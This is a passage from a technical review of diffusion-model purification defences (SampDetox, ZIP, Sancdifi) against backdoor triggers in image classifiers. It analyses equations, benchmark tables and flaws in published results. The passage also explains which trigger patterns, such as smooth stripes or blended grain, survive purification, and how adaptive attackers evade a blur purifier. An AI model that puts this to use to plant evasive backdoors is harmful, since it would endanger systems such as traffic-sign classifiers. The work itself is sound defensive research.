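| | CA | PA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep, 20 steps | 90.65% | 86.43% | 1.73% |
| Average of the five first-stage results | 89.50% | 86.88% | 3.65% |

CA and PA differ by about a point or less, but ASR is more than twice as high in the second row. Rounding cannot explain the ASR gap, because WaNet and BPP alone would produce an average of 2.35% even if the other three attacks never succeeded.

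The part of the sweep that varies the second stage has a similar problem. At the recommended setting, the average CA for the five visible attacks is 92.02%. In the main results, the classifiers for these attacks average 89.11% without any defence. If the classifiers are the same, purification would have to make clean photos easier to classify, which is unlikely. Yang and colleagues may have used different classifiers for the sweep, but they do not explain the difference, and they report no error bars.

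The disagreement affects how to interpret the result at step 20. An ASR of 1.73% is close to the rate expected from accidental errors, which would mean that weak noise and denoising disable these triggers almost completely. An ASR near 6% for WaNet and BPP suggests that some of their triggers still work.

The shape of the sweep is more trustworthy than its exact values. If all eight rows come from the same classifiers, they show ASR dropping quickly and then levelling off while CA keeps falling. An unexplained two-point gap could not account for ASR dropping from 27.58% to 1.73%, or for CA falling by almost ten points. The sweep supports using weak noise against faint triggers on CIFAR-10, but it does not establish that 20 steps is the best setting or that 1.73% is the ASR to expect.

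### Whether a noise level carries over to larger photos

CIFAR-10 photos are 32×32 pixels, much smaller than those from a car's camera. Yu and colleagues also tested SampDetox on 256×256 images from Imagenette, a set of ordinary photographs in ten classes. There, it barely lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of Blended, from 99.77% without a defence to 97.71%. In the same group's CIFAR-10 runs, SampDetox lowered Blended's ASR to 0.72%.

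The size of the photos may be one reason. As in the DiffPure trial on enlarged photos, going from 32 to 256 pixels a side multiplies the separation $d$ by eight if the trigger covers the same share of the photo and changes each value by the same amount.

A related problem in generating images with diffusion models is that noise that obscures a large shape in a small image can leave it clear in a big one. Hoogeboom, Heek and Salimans (2023), in *simple diffusion*, calculate that averaging over blocks of $s \times s$ pixels raises the ratio of content to noise by a factor of $s$, because the independent noise partly cancels. *Relay Diffusion* (2023) reports that noise suited to 64×64 images may fail to corrupt 256×256 ones. Chen (2023), in *On the Importance of Noise Scheduling for Diffusion Models*, found that the best schedule becomes noisier as images grow, because neighbouring pixels share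 more information.

Hoogeboom and colleagues compensate by lowering the ratio of content to noise in proportion to the image's width. With SampDetox's cosine schedule, their rule would turn 20 steps at 32×32 into about 200 at 256×256, and 120 steps into about 640. These figures are only a starting point. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) derives a similar correction by assuming an image of one constant colour, but calls that assumption unrealistic and sets the correction's strength partly through a human preference study.

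In the runs of Yu and colleagues, SampDetox lowered clean accuracy by an average of 11.2 points on CIFAR-10 but only 0.5 points on Imagenette. This is consistent with noise that was too weak for Imagenette's larger photos. If the step numbers stayed the same, the noise would have left both the image content and the Blended trigger intact. The datasets and diffusion models also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of image size.

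Another result from the same Imagenette experiments is evidence against this explanation. Semantic Blended mixes in a cartoon of a blue elephant at a rate of 0.1, half the rate Blended uses for its random pattern. SampDetox reduced its ASR to 1.19%. If the two patterns have similar contrast, the elephant's separation at 256×256 is about half that of the random pattern, but still about four times that of Blended on CIFAR-10, where SampDetox succeeded. If a large separation were enough to protect a trigger, SampDetox should have failed to remove the elephant.

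The averaging argument doesn't explain this result either. Averaging over blocks of pixels preserves much of the elephant's strength because the elephant is a large shape, but it weakens a random pattern along with the purifier's noise. By that reasoning, the elephant should have been harder to remove.

The kind of pattern evidently matters too. The denoiser takes the step number as input and removes about as much noise as that step implies, roughly 5 brightness levels at step 20. If the random pattern takes all brightness values equally often, blending it in at a rate of 0.2 adds grain of about 15 levels. Much of that grain could remain, and in an example from Yu and colleagues, noise is still visible across the whole photo after purification. Their own method, SemPurify, first blurs the photo, which averages out fine grain. It left an ASR of only 0.28%.

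But the same mismatch exists on CIFAR-10, where SampDetox stopped the attack. Size and pattern may work together, since a classifier given 64 times as many pixels might recognise a much fainter remnant of the grain. The elephant backdoor was also weaker before any defence, with an ASR of 84.44%, so a little damage may have been enough to disable it.

Removal worked better on larger images when the trigger was a small patch. SampDetox left an ASR of 0.96% against BadNets on Imagenette. Yang and colleagues also tested it on 224×224 face photos, using a diffusion model trained on the same collection, and the remaining ASR was 1.36% for BadNets and 1.29% for WaNet. Separating the effect of image size from that of the trigger pattern would require repeating the sweep at 256×256 with both kinds of Blended trigger at the same blending rate.

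## Regenerating an image from a blurred copy: ZIP

SampDetox has to keep its noise weak because the noised photo is the denoiser's only record of the sign. ZIP, the method of Shi and colleagues, keeps a separate record by making a damaged copy of the photo, usually a blurred one. It then starts from pure noise and generates a new photo consistent with the copy, so the original photo affects the new one only through the copy. The copy keeps the sign's overall shape and colour, but it may also keep part of the trigger.

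The defender therefore chooses how much to blur the image instead of how much noise to add. A weak blur may leave the trigger working, while a strong one removes the strokes that distinguish a 3 from an 8, so the diffusion model has to generate new ones.

### Splitting a photo into coarse and fine parts

ZIP damages the photo with a linear operation $A$, such as average pooling or grayscale conversion. Average pooling divides the photo into square blocks and replaces each block with its mean. The kernel size is the side length of a block, so a kernel size of 2 shrinks a 32×32 photo to 16×16. Grayscale conversion replaces the three colour values of each pixel with their mean.

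*Lite-BD* compares spatial transformations and finds that shrinking an image and enlarging it again disrupts triggers best. Average pooling is one way to shrink an image, but Yu and colleagues point out that blurring often degrades it. ZIP's generation stage is meant to repair this damage.

To return the small copy to full size, ZIP uses a second operation, $A^\dagger$, the pseudo-inverse of $A$. For average pooling, $A^\dagger$ writes each mean back into every pixel of its block. Applying $A$ and then $A^\dagger$ to a photo $x$ gives a blocky, blurred version, $A^\dagger A x$. The photo is then the sum of this version and whatever the blur removed:

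$$x = A^\dagger A\,x + (I - A^\dagger A)\,x$$

Here $I$ is the operation that changes nothing. The equation is true of any photo, since it only subtracts the blurred version and adds it back. Its use lies in how the two terms behave under pooling. Pooling an already blocky photo gives the same means again, so $AA^\dagger A = A$, and therefore

$$A(I - A^\dagger A)\,x = Ax - AA^\dagger A\,x = 0$$

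Suppose a 2×2 block has the brightness values 200, 180, 100 and 80. Its mean is 140, so the coarse part is four pixels of 140. The fine part is +60, +40, −40 and −60, which averages to zero. Changes to the fine part don't affect the pooled copy as long as they average to zero in each block. With grayscale conversion, the coarse part is the brightness of each pixel and the fine part is its colour.

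### Generating a photo that agrees with the copy

Let $x$ be the clean photo and $p$ the change made by the trigger, as before. The defender receives $x+p$ and computes the damaged copy $y = A(x+p)$. Because $A$ is linear, $y$ is the sum of the pooled photo $Ax$ and the pooled trigger $Ap$. Enlarging the copy and subtracting the trigger's share gives the coarse part of the clean photo, $A^\dagger A x = A^\dagger y - A^\dagger A p$. With this, the split becomes

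$$x = A^\dagger y - A^\dagger A\,p + (I - A^\dagger A)\,x$$

The copy contains no fine part, so ZIP takes it from the diffusion model. At step $t$, the network predicts the noise in the current picture $x_t$, and the jump formula turns this prediction into an estimate $\hat{x}_0$ of the finished photo. An ideal purifier would keep only the fine part of that estimate:

$$A^\dagger y - A^\dagger A\,p + (I - A^\dagger A)\,\hat{x}_0$$

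The defender does not know $p$, and a defender who did could simply subtract it from the photo. ZIP therefore leaves out the middle term and uses

$$\hat{x}_0^{\,y} = A^\dagger y + (I - A^\dagger A)\,\hat{x}_0$$

Shi and colleagues write the same correction for the noisy picture instead of the finished one. Multiplying by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ and adding back the predicted noise gives their version:

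$$\hat{x}_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,A^\dagger y + (I - A^\dagger A)\,x_t + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,A^\dagger A\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

In this form, the missing trigger term is $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,A^\dagger A p$.

The basic procedure has three steps, which ZIP repeats until no noise remains:

1. The network predicts the noise in the current picture, which gives an estimate of the finished photo.
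2. ZIP replaces the coarse part of that estimate with the enlarged copy.
3. The DDIM formula returns the result to the next lower noise level.

Shi and colleagues use a pretrained OpenAI model and jump 50 steps at a time, so a full run takes about 20 rounds. If the defender uses two transformations, ZIP computes a corrected picture for each and averages the two results.

The estimate without the trigger term comes from image restoration. *Zero-Shot Image Restoration Using Denoising Diffusion Null-Space Model* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2022) introduced it as part of DDNM, a method for sharpening, colouring or filling in damaged photos with a diffusion model not trained for the task. In that setting, the damaged photo is trustworthy and the output should match it, whereas in a backdoor defence the copy may contain a trigger.

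### What remains of the trigger

Shi and colleagues give three reasons for ignoring the trigger term. The factor $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ is close to 0 when the reverse process starts, triggers are usually faint compared with the photo, and pooling removes the abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels that many triggers contain.

The starting value of $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ gives little protection, because the factor rises to 1 by the end, when the photo takes its final form. A patch is also not faint in the area it covers, because it completely replaces those pixels. The argument therefore depends mostly on pooling.

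They also prove an error bound. Let $\delta_t$ be the difference between ZIP's picture at step $t$ and the picture from an ideal run that knew $p$, with the blurred trigger $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,A^\dagger A p$ added to it. The theorem states that

$$\|A\,\delta_t\| \le \frac{(1-\bar\alpha_t)\sqrt{\alpha_{t+1}}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t+1}}}\;\|A\|\;\|\epsilon'_{t+1}\|$$

where $\epsilon'_{t+1}$ is the change that the blurred trigger causes in the network's noise prediction. For average pooling with kernel $n$, $\|A\|$ is $1/n$. Shi and colleagues describe the fraction as small at the start of the reverse process, but on the linear schedule it is about 0.99 there and reaches 0 only at the end. They argue informally that $\epsilon'$ is small. Their lemma says only that it is Gaussian, which puts no limit on its size.

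Even a tight bound would not show that ZIP removes the trigger, because the picture it stays close to still contains the blurred trigger. The corollary makes this explicit. If $x_0$ is the output of the ideal run, ZIP's output is

$$x_0 + A^\dagger A\,p + \delta_0, \qquad A\,\delta_0 = 0$$

The remaining error $\delta_0$ consists entirely of fine detail, and the theorem does not limit its size. ZIP could draw the strokes of a digit wrongly without violating the bound.

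A shorter argument leads to the same place. Wang and colleagues point out that pooling the corrected estimate gives back the damaged copy exactly:

$$A\,\hat{x}_0^{\,y} = AA^\dagger y + A(I - A^\dagger A)\,\hat{x}_0 = y$$

This guarantees that a restored image is faithful to the input, but it also means the carmaker's new photo of the stop sign contains everything that survived the blur, including part of the patch.

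How much survives depends on the pattern. Suppose that the photo is mid-grey and the trigger makes some pixels white (+1) and others black (−1). Pooling with kernel 2 and enlarging the result has these effects on a 2×2 checkerboard and a 2×2 white patch that each fill one block:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

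The checkerboard vanishes because its changes cancel out. The white patch passes through unchanged because every pixel already equals the mean of its block.

The trigger's position also matters, since it may not line up with the blocks. The values below are calculated for a grey photo 32 pixels wide. The last column compares the lengths $\|A^\dagger A p\|$ and $\|p\|$.

| Trigger | What kernel 2 leaves | Length remaining |
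|---|---|---|
| 2×2 checkerboard filling one block | nothing | 0% |
| 3×3 checkerboard in the lower right corner | one block changed by a quarter of the original strength | 17% |
| 2×2 white patch filling one block | the whole patch | 100% |
| 2×2 white patch, one pixel off in both directions | a 4×4 patch at a quarter of the strength | 50% |

Yang and colleagues tested SampDetox with the 3×3 checkerboard as the BadNets trigger, and a weak blur removes most of that pattern. Shi and colleagues used randomly generated patches instead, 2×2 on small photos and 9×9 on large ones. If the changes to the pixels are independent and average to zero, pooling with kernel $n$ reduces the typical length of a random pattern to about $1/n$. A particular 2×2 pattern can shrink by more or less than this. For example, one with mostly bright pixels resembles the white patch.

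Broad, smooth triggers are harder to remove. SIG's stripes, which SampDetox's first stage left almost untouched, change little from one pixel to the next, so a 2×2 blur would keep nearly all of them. Shi and colleagues report no results for SIG.

In this basic form, ZIP works only if the classifier ignores the blurred trigger, and a defender without access to the classifier cannot check that in advance. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, a single coloured pixel still activated the backdoor after a weak blur. *BadToken* (2025) describes a similar failure in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images in text. After ZIP, the trigger patterns, especially patches, largely kept the features that activate the backdoor.

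### Letting the diffusion model overrule the copy

Shi and colleagues saw that the missing term matters more as $\bar\alpha_t$ rises, so they added a confidence weight. It mixes the corrected picture $\hat{x}_t$ with the uncorrected one:

$$\tilde{x}_t = (1-\bar\alpha_t^{\,\lambda})\,\hat{x}_t + \bar\alpha_t^{\,\lambda}\,x_t$$

The defender chooses $\lambda \ge 0$. At $\lambda = 0$, the corrected picture has no weight, and the model generates an image unrelated to the input. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the weight of the uncorrected picture approaches 0, and ZIP keeps the output consistent with the blurred copy until the end. At values in between, the correction is strong early and fades as the picture becomes clearer.

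The effect is easier to see in the estimate of the finished photo, where the same formula becomes

$$\tilde{x}_0 = \hat{x}_0 + (1-\bar\alpha_t^{\,\lambda})\,A^\dagger\,(y - A\hat{x}_0)$$

The difference $y - A\hat{x}_0$ is the mismatch between the damaged copy and the pooled estimate. ZIP corrects only a fraction of this mismatch in each round. Shi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 2 for Blended and to 10 for BadNets and PhysicalBA. On the linear schedule, the fractions in the last few hundred steps work out as follows:

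| Step $t$ | Mismatch corrected, $\lambda = 2$ | Mismatch corrected, $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 84% | almost 100% |
| 200 | 57% | 98% |
| 100 | 20% | 66% |
| 50 | 6% | 25% |

With $\lambda = 2$, the blurred copy barely constrains the diffusion model by step 100, when the picture still contains noise of about 40 brightness levels. ZIP therefore ends with something like a short run of DiffPure on a picture whose trigger is already blurred. In those last steps, the model can smooth away a remnant of the trigger that the copy would have forced it to keep, but it can also change real content for the same reason.

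Because of this freedom, the theorem does not cover the tested version of ZIP; it describes the method without the confidence weight. If $\lambda$ were infinite, the output would contain the corollary's blurred trigger $A^\dagger A p$.

A comparison on Imagenette shows how much the confidence weight can matter. Shi and colleagues ran ZIP, DDNM and DiffPure with the same diffusion steps and noise schedule, and blurred the input the same way for ZIP and DDNM. DDNM has no confidence weight, which corresponds to an infinite $\lambda$.

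| Defence | BadNets: CA | BadNets: ASR | BadNets: PA | Blended: CA | Blended: ASR | Blended: PA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.99% | 94.53% | 14.98% | 86.14% | 99.85% | 10.19% |
| Blur alone | 81.47% | 16.45% | 79.94% | 78.95% | 79.41% | 25.57% |
| DiffPure | 78.85% | 91.41% | 18.11% | 80.63% | 43.82% | 56.68% |
| Blur, then DiffPure | 75.13% | 10.16% | 74.31% | 75.89% | 13.53% | 73.98% |
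| Blur, then DDNM | 84.56% | 9.14% | 82.24% | 85.37% | 93.37% | 15.46% |
| ZIP | 84.05% | 7.55% | 83.97% | 81.42% | 8.35% | 78.36% |

Against BadNets, DDNM does almost as well as ZIP. The classifier seems to ignore what remains of the small patch after blurring, so keeping the output consistent with the blurred copy does no harm. Against Blended, ZIP does far better than DDNM. The blurred trigger still works on 79.41% of photos, and DDNM raises this to 93.37%. Shi and colleagues explain that DDNM restores the attack pattern along with the photo. It may be treating the remaining grain as texture and sharpening it.

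ZIP starts from a similar copy and reduces the rate to 8.35%. If the two implementations differ only in the confidence weight, then the weight defeats this trigger and lowers clean accuracy by about four points compared with DDNM. Shi and colleagues did not run ZIP with different values of $\lambda$, which would have tested this more directly.

Without a blur, DiffPure fails against the 9×9 patch, leaving an ASR of 91.41%. In the trial by Sun and colleagues, only about 16% of small-patch attacks on CIFAR-10 got through. The two groups used different photos and triggers, and probably different noise levels, but the gap shows that one DiffPure result does not reliably predict another. Blurring the image first stops most of the attacks here. However, DiffPure does not refer to a copy of the image during generation, so it does not recover the detail lost to the blur, and clean accuracy falls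 by ten points.

### Results on three benchmarks

The main experiments used ResNet-34, a common 34-layer image classifier. Shi and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training images using one of three attacks: BadNets, PhysicalBA or Blended. Blended mixed a random pattern into the images at a rate of 0.2. ZIP combined blurring with grayscale conversion on CIFAR-10 and used blurring alone on GTSRB and Imagenette. The researchers compared ZIP with plain blurring and with ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image and pads the border. The table gives averages over the three attacks.

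| Benchmark | Defence | CA | ASR | PA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 82.62% | 99.56% | 10.41% |
| | ShrinkPad | 68.23% | 34.04% | 40.57% |
| | Blur alone | 51.98% | 8.64% | 48.25% |
| | ZIP | 77.23% | 5.87% | 72.47% |
| GTSRB | None | 96.65% | 99.96% | 5.73% |
| | ShrinkPad | 84.17% | 38.78% | 46.98% |
| | Blur alone | 93.55% | 7.98% | 86.52% |
| | ZIP | 95.79% | 7.10% | 90.74% |
| Imagenette | None | 87.27% | 89.11% | 19.82% |
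| | ShrinkPad | 78.50% | 42.00% | 39.96% |
| | Blur alone | 81.75% | 42.75% | 60.13% |
| | ZIP | 84.24% | 8.94% | 82.96% |

ZIP has the best average in every column, but the diffusion model helps much more on some benchmarks than on others. On CIFAR-10, it raises clean accuracy by 25 points over blurring alone. On traffic signs with a BadNets patch, as in the carmaker example, blurring alone restores the correct label for 95.11% of signs, and ZIP restores it for 96.03%. ZIP's gain on signs is larger for the other two triggers, about four points of PA for PhysicalBA and seven for Blended.

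The ASR figures for GTSRB overstate how often attacks succeed, because they include signs that truly belong to the target class, about 5.70% of the test set. Against BadNets, ZIP's PA of 96.03% and ASR of 6.19% add up to more than 100%, which is possible only if those signs count towards both. A perfect purifier would therefore have an ASR of 5.70%, so with ZIP's average of 7.10%, attacks could have succeeded on only one or two signs in a hundred.

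It is less clear how Shi and colleagues calculated ASR on the other benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, they seem to have excluded photos from the target class, because several methods have an ASR far below the 10% that such photos would contribute. The Imagenette figures are consistent with either including or excluding them. If they were included, most of ZIP's 8.94% ASR could come from target-class photos that were labeled correctly. PA does not have this problem.

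By that measure, ZIP is weakest against Blended on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate falls from 99.96% to 7.75%, but PA is only 57.98%, so about a third of the triggered photos get a wrong label that the attacker didn't choose. Both simpler defences have a lower ASR, 2.28% for ShrinkPad and 3.04% for blurring, but they cause even more wrong labels.

Clean photos keep an accuracy of 72.62% after the same treatment, so purification alone doesn't account for all of these errors. Blending makes each image 80% photo and 20% random pattern. Even if pooling averaged the pattern to a uniform grey, the blurred copy would have a fifth less contrast than the clean photo, and ZIP partly constrains its output to match that copy.

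Shi and colleagues also ran BDMAE on their CIFAR-10 classifiers. Against BadNets, it did better than ZIP, with an ASR of 1.12% to ZIP's 5.53% and a CA of 81.44% to ZIP's 78.97%. Against Blended, whose trigger has no region to find and repaint, BDMAE left an ASR of 99.88%. BDMAE would have been the better choice for a defender who knew that the trigger was a patch, but ZIP is designed for defenders who don't know what kind of trigger they face.

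### Settings that changed with the attack

Shi and colleagues ran ZIP on Imagenette with three kernel sizes and with grayscale conversion to see which transformation works best. Each cell gives CA, ASR and PA in per cent.

| Transformation | BadNets | Blended | PhysicalBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel 2 | 84.05 / 7.55 / 83.97 | 84.05 / 26.11 / 63.46 | 90.24 / 22.88 / 79.89 |
| Kernel 4 | 82.77 / 7.15 / 82.39 | 81.42 / 8.35 / 78.36 | 87.26 / 10.91 / 86.54 |
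| Kernel 8 | 72.38 / 13.41 / 72.50 | 71.03 / 7.69 / 67.13 | 76.58 / 19.43 / 76.43 |
| Grayscale | 70.52 / 10.79 / 68.61 | 79.79 / 99.40 / 10.59 | 76.66 / 17.51 / 74.87 |

The Blended column matches what averaging does to a random pattern. If the pattern's pixels are independent, blurring reduces their variation from about 15 brightness levels to about 7 with kernel 2, 4 with kernel 4 and 2 with kernel 8. ASR drops sharply between kernels 2 and 4 and hardly at all after that, while the photos keep losing content as the kernel grows.

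The attack's success depends on more than the strength of the grain. Grayscale conversion averages the three colours, which leaves a grain of 8 or 9 levels if the pattern is also independent across them. That is only slightly more than kernel 2 leaves, yet the attack works on 99.40% of photos after grayscale conversion, compared with 26.11% for kernel 2. Grayscale conversion keeps every pixel separate, so the grain stays as sharp as it was when the classifier learned it.

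Strengthening the blur from kernel 4 to kernel 8 almost doubles ASR for both patch attacks. An 8×8 block is nearly as large as the 9×9 patch, and the blur removes so much of the photo that clean accuracy drops by about ten points. The classifier may default to the target label when it can't recognise the photo.

The published Imagenette figures for BadNets are identical to the kernel 2 entry in the same table, while those for Blended and PhysicalBA are identical to the kernel 4 entries. Shi and colleagues therefore used a weaker blur for BadNets than for the other two attacks in their main results. A zero-shot defender could not have made that choice, because they are not supposed to know which attack is in use. The appendix gives no reason for the difference.

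Using one kernel size for all three attacks shows how much the choice affects the averages:

| Kernel size | CA | ASR | PA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published (2 for BadNets, 4 for the others) | 84.24% | 8.94% | 82.96% |
| 2 for all | 86.11% | 18.85% | 75.77% |
| 4 for all | 83.82% | 8.80% | 82.43% |
| 8 for all | 73.33% | 13.51% | 72.02% |

Using kernel 4 throughout lowers CA and PA by about half a point and leaves ASR practically unchanged, so the published Imagenette results do not depend on switching kernels. However, getting them requires knowing that 4 is a good size. The carmaker could measure only CA, which is highest with kernel 2, and using kernel 2 would raise the average ASR to 18.85%.

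The change in $\lambda$ from 10 for patches to 2 for Blended may matter more. Shi and colleagues say they chose $\lambda$ for good fidelity scores such as PSNR. A defender could also measure fidelity on ordinary photos, but would have no reason from those scores to use different values for patches and blended patterns. They also report no results for a single $\lambda$ across all attacks. DDNM's ASR of 93.37% suggests that Blended survives when the output follows the copy too closely, and the output follows it much more closely at $\lambda = 10$ than at $\lambda = 2$. Without knowing the attack, the carmaker could set $\lambda$ to 10 and be well protected against patches but not against Blended. A value of 2 might work for both, but could degrade photos with patches by an unknown amount.

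### An attacker who expects the purifier

Shi and colleagues also tested attackers who anticipate a purifier that combines blurring with grayscale conversion. On CIFAR-10, the BadNets version of this attack succeeded on 79.89% of triggered photos against that purifier, compared with 24.00% without a purifier. They recommend switching to a transformation that the attacker did not expect, but this helped only sometimes. Blurring alone reduced the BadNets figure to 18.47%, while grayscale conversion alone reduced it only to 73.52%. For Blended, the figure fell from 75.21% with both transformations to 28.83% with blurring alone and 40.71% with grayscale conversion alone.

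## Purifying only the regions or images that look suspicious

DiffPure and ZIP change the whole photo, including the parts that no attacker touched. Selective purification looks for signs of a trigger and then changes only the regions or images that look suspicious. On the carmaker's patched stop sign, it would ideally replace the patched corner and leave the rest of the sign unchanged. Because most of the photo stays the same, the purifier can alter the suspicious part much more heavily than it could alter the whole photo.

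Purifying only suspicious regions or images preserves the rest, but any trigger that the purifier misses reaches the classifier intact. BDMAE, for example, had high fidelity scores, but many attacks survived it. The success of this approach depends heavily on how a method identifies what is suspicious.

### Finding the pixels that sway the classifier

May, Tatro and colleagues proposed Sancdifi in *Salient Conditional Diffusion for Backdoors* (2023) and also described it in the preprint *Salient Conditional Diffusion for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023). It starts with a saliency map, which scores each pixel by its influence on the classifier's label. A trigger has to influence the label to work, so it should stand out on the map. Sancdifi adds the strongest noise to the most salient pixels and regenerates them with a DDPM.

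A method called RISE can produce the map without access to the classifier's parameters, which makes Sancdifi a black-box defense. RISE hides random parts of the photo many times, records the classifier's score for the label each time, and averages the masks, giving more weight to those with high scores. Yang and colleagues used 2,000 masks per photo when they tested Sancdifi, so each photo required 2,000 queries to the classifier.

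May and colleagues report that Sancdifi is highly effective at removing triggers and reliably recovers the salient features of clean photos. Yang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 only partly support this. Sancdifi reduced the attack success rate of the BadNets checkerboard to 1.92%, slightly lower than SampDetox did, but across ten attacks it lowered average clean accuracy from 90.9% to 75.5%.

Oddly, the classifier did better on purified BadNets photos (PA 89.55%) than on purified clean ones (CA 76.59%). The same gap appeared for TrojanNN and on traffic signs. This is probably because Sancdifi uses the saliency map to regenerate the most salient pixels. When a patch controls the label, those pixels are in the patch, so Sancdifi spares the object. A clean photo has no patch, so the most salient pixels belong to the object. On a clean stop sign, for example, Sancdifi would add the most noise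 to the features that make it recognisable.

The map cannot separate a trigger that covers the whole photo from the object, a criticism Yu and colleagues make of both Sancdifi and BDMAE. Against the Blended attack, Sancdifi left an ASR of 15.06% and a PA of only 51.12%.

### Finding the pixels that the denoiser changes

SampDetox looks for triggers without consulting the classifier. Its first stage, the weak noising and denoising of the whole photo, also produces a comparison image. If the diffusion model has never seen triggers, it should restore ordinary content well and triggers badly, so the places where the output differs most from the input are suspicious. The full algorithm has four steps:

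1. Add noise to the whole photo up to step $t_1 = 20$, then run the reverse process to get a first result, $\hat{x}_0$.
2. Compare the input with $\hat{x}_0$ in a small window around each pixel. The SSIM scores of these windows form a map $M$.
3. Give each pixel $i$ its own noise level $m_i$, up to $t_2 = 120$, and add that much noise to $\hat{x}_0$.
4. Run the reverse process from step 120 down to 1. At step $t$, update only the pixels with $m_i > t$ and leave the others alone.

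A pixel with $m_i = 60$ thus stays unchanged until the reverse process reaches its level. Its cleaner neighbours are part of the network's input throughout and can guide the restoration. However, the network receives a single step number for the whole picture, although the noise varies from pixel to pixel. DDPM training uses evenly noised pictures, so SampDetox runs the network on a kind of input it was not trained on.

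The published algorithm sets the noise level to

$$m_i = t_2\,M_i$$

This formula must be a mistake, or $M$ must mean something other than SSIM. SSIM is 1 where nothing changed, so it would add the most noise to the pixels that look least suspicious. But Yang and colleagues write that clean photos receive only a little noise in the second stage. A rule such as $m_i = t_2(1-M_i)$ would do that.

The reported results also fit the text better than the formula. Averaged over the ten attacks, CA is 88.2% after the first stage and 88.6% after both. In a separate sweep, 40 steps of noise over the whole photo reduced CA to 82.30%, so 120 steps over most of the photo would have lowered it noticeably.

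Even at full strength, the second stage adds too little noise to hide a patch. Under the cosine schedule, the 3×3 patch from the earlier calculation still has a separation $d$ of about 26 at step 120 if the first stage leaves it intact. Removing the patch therefore still depends on the denoiser, though the stronger noise gives it more freedom to redraw that region.

### Whether triggered regions really change more

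Yang and colleagues support the localisation step with a theorem. Let $R_p$ be the triggered region of a photo, with $n_1$ pixels, and $R_c$ a clean region with $n_2$ pixels. If $x_0$ is the triggered photo and $\hat{x}_0$ its denoised version, the theorem states that

$$\frac{\|R_p(\hat{x}_0)-R_p(x_0)\|_2}{n_1} > \frac{\|R_c(\hat{x}_0)-R_c(x_0)\|_2}{n_2}$$

In words, triggered regions change more per pixel than clean ones. The proof treats denoising as a single jump back to step 0. Under the jump formula, the change in the photo is

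$$\hat{x}_0 - x_0 = \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}\;\bigl(\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\bigr)$$

The change in each pixel is therefore the network's error in predicting the noise there, multiplied by a factor that is the same for every pixel. The proof then assumes that this error is larger at triggered pixels, since the training images contained no triggers. Apart from the constant factor, this assumption is the theorem itself, so the proof adds nothing to the intuition that a denoiser restores familiar content better.

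The intuition can fail when a clean region has fine texture. A denoiser can restore a patch of clear sky from the surrounding pixels, but it cannot separate the grain of a gravel road from the noise. The table shows what an ideal denoiser would do to three clean regions at step 20, when the noise strength is 5.3 brightness levels. The figures are based on the assumptions that fine detail varies independently from pixel to pixel and that the second stage uses $120 \times (1-\text{SSIM})$ steps. None of them come from Yang and colleagues.

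| Clean region | Strength of fine detail (levels) | Typical change (levels) | SSIM | Second-stage steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | 1 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 2 |
| Worn paint | 5 | 3.6 | 0.86 | 17 |
| Gravel | 20 | 5.2 | 0.97 | 4 |

Gravel changes about five times as much as sky, although neither contains a trigger. A smooth trigger might change as little as sky, because the denoiser can predict it from neighbouring pixels. In a photo of a striped sign beside a gravel road, the clean region could then change more than the triggered one, contrary to the theorem.

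The SSIM map is less strict than the theorem's measure because it accounts for local contrast, and it marks the gravel as mostly unchanged. The worst case is faint texture about as strong as the noise, where the second stage still adds only 17 steps. Mistaking texture for a trigger therefore removes some detail, which matters most when the label depends on texture. It is more serious to mistake a smooth trigger for ordinary content, because the trigger then stays in the photo.

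### What the second stage achieves

The table gives Yang and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 results, with PA and ASR in per cent. Without a defence, every attack has a PA of about 10% and an ASR above 90%.

| Attack | Sancdifi | BDMAE | ZIP | SampDetox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 89.55 / 1.92 | 90.10 / 2.32 | 86.52 / 7.17 | 90.15 / 2.11 |
| SIG | 43.73 / 29.58 | 10.08 / 96.65 | 35.60 / 36.58 | 65.06 / 11.03 |
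| LC | 51.78 / 3.64 | 73.39 / 2.01 | 74.92 / 2.06 | 74.36 / 1.55 |
| TrojanNN | 90.84 / 1.81 | 89.35 / 2.47 | 86.91 / 7.10 | 89.95 / 1.86 |
| Dynamic | 68.89 / 7.92 | 75.78 / 12.57 | 80.19 / 2.75 | 88.62 / 1.45 |
| Blended | 51.12 / 15.06 | 14.88 / 96.46 | 63.81 / 8.72 | 86.65 / 1.96 |
| LF | 49.95 / 16.57 | 13.63 / 80.97 | 86.59 / 5.85 | 87.40 / 3.02 |
| WaNet | 42.97 / 14.35 | 23.19 / 50.63 | 85.22 / 8.36 | 88.92 / 5.59 |
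| ISSBA | 52.05 / 14.20 | 53.12 / 22.39 | 85.46 / 1.79 | 86.51 / 1.60 |
| BPP | 50.42 / 15.25 | 21.73 / 53.46 | 82.94 / 7.20 | 84.83 / 6.15 |
| Average | 59.13 / 12.03 | 46.53 / 41.99 | 76.82 / 8.76 | 84.25 / 3.63 |

On both PA and ASR, SampDetox is best against eight of the ten attacks and narrowly behind on the other two. BDMAE matches it on patch attacks but lets through nearly all SIG and Blended attacks.

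The second stage matters most for the conspicuous triggers that still work after weak noise. It reduces the ASR from 46.86% to 1.86% for TrojanNN, from 34.75% to 1.55% for LC, and from 92.33% to 11.03% for SIG. The SIG result is better than expected from the argument about smooth triggers. Although the first stage left the stripes working, it must have altered them enough for them to show up in the map. Still, only 65.06% of the striped photos get their true label back, and another 24% get a wrong label that the attacker didn't choose.

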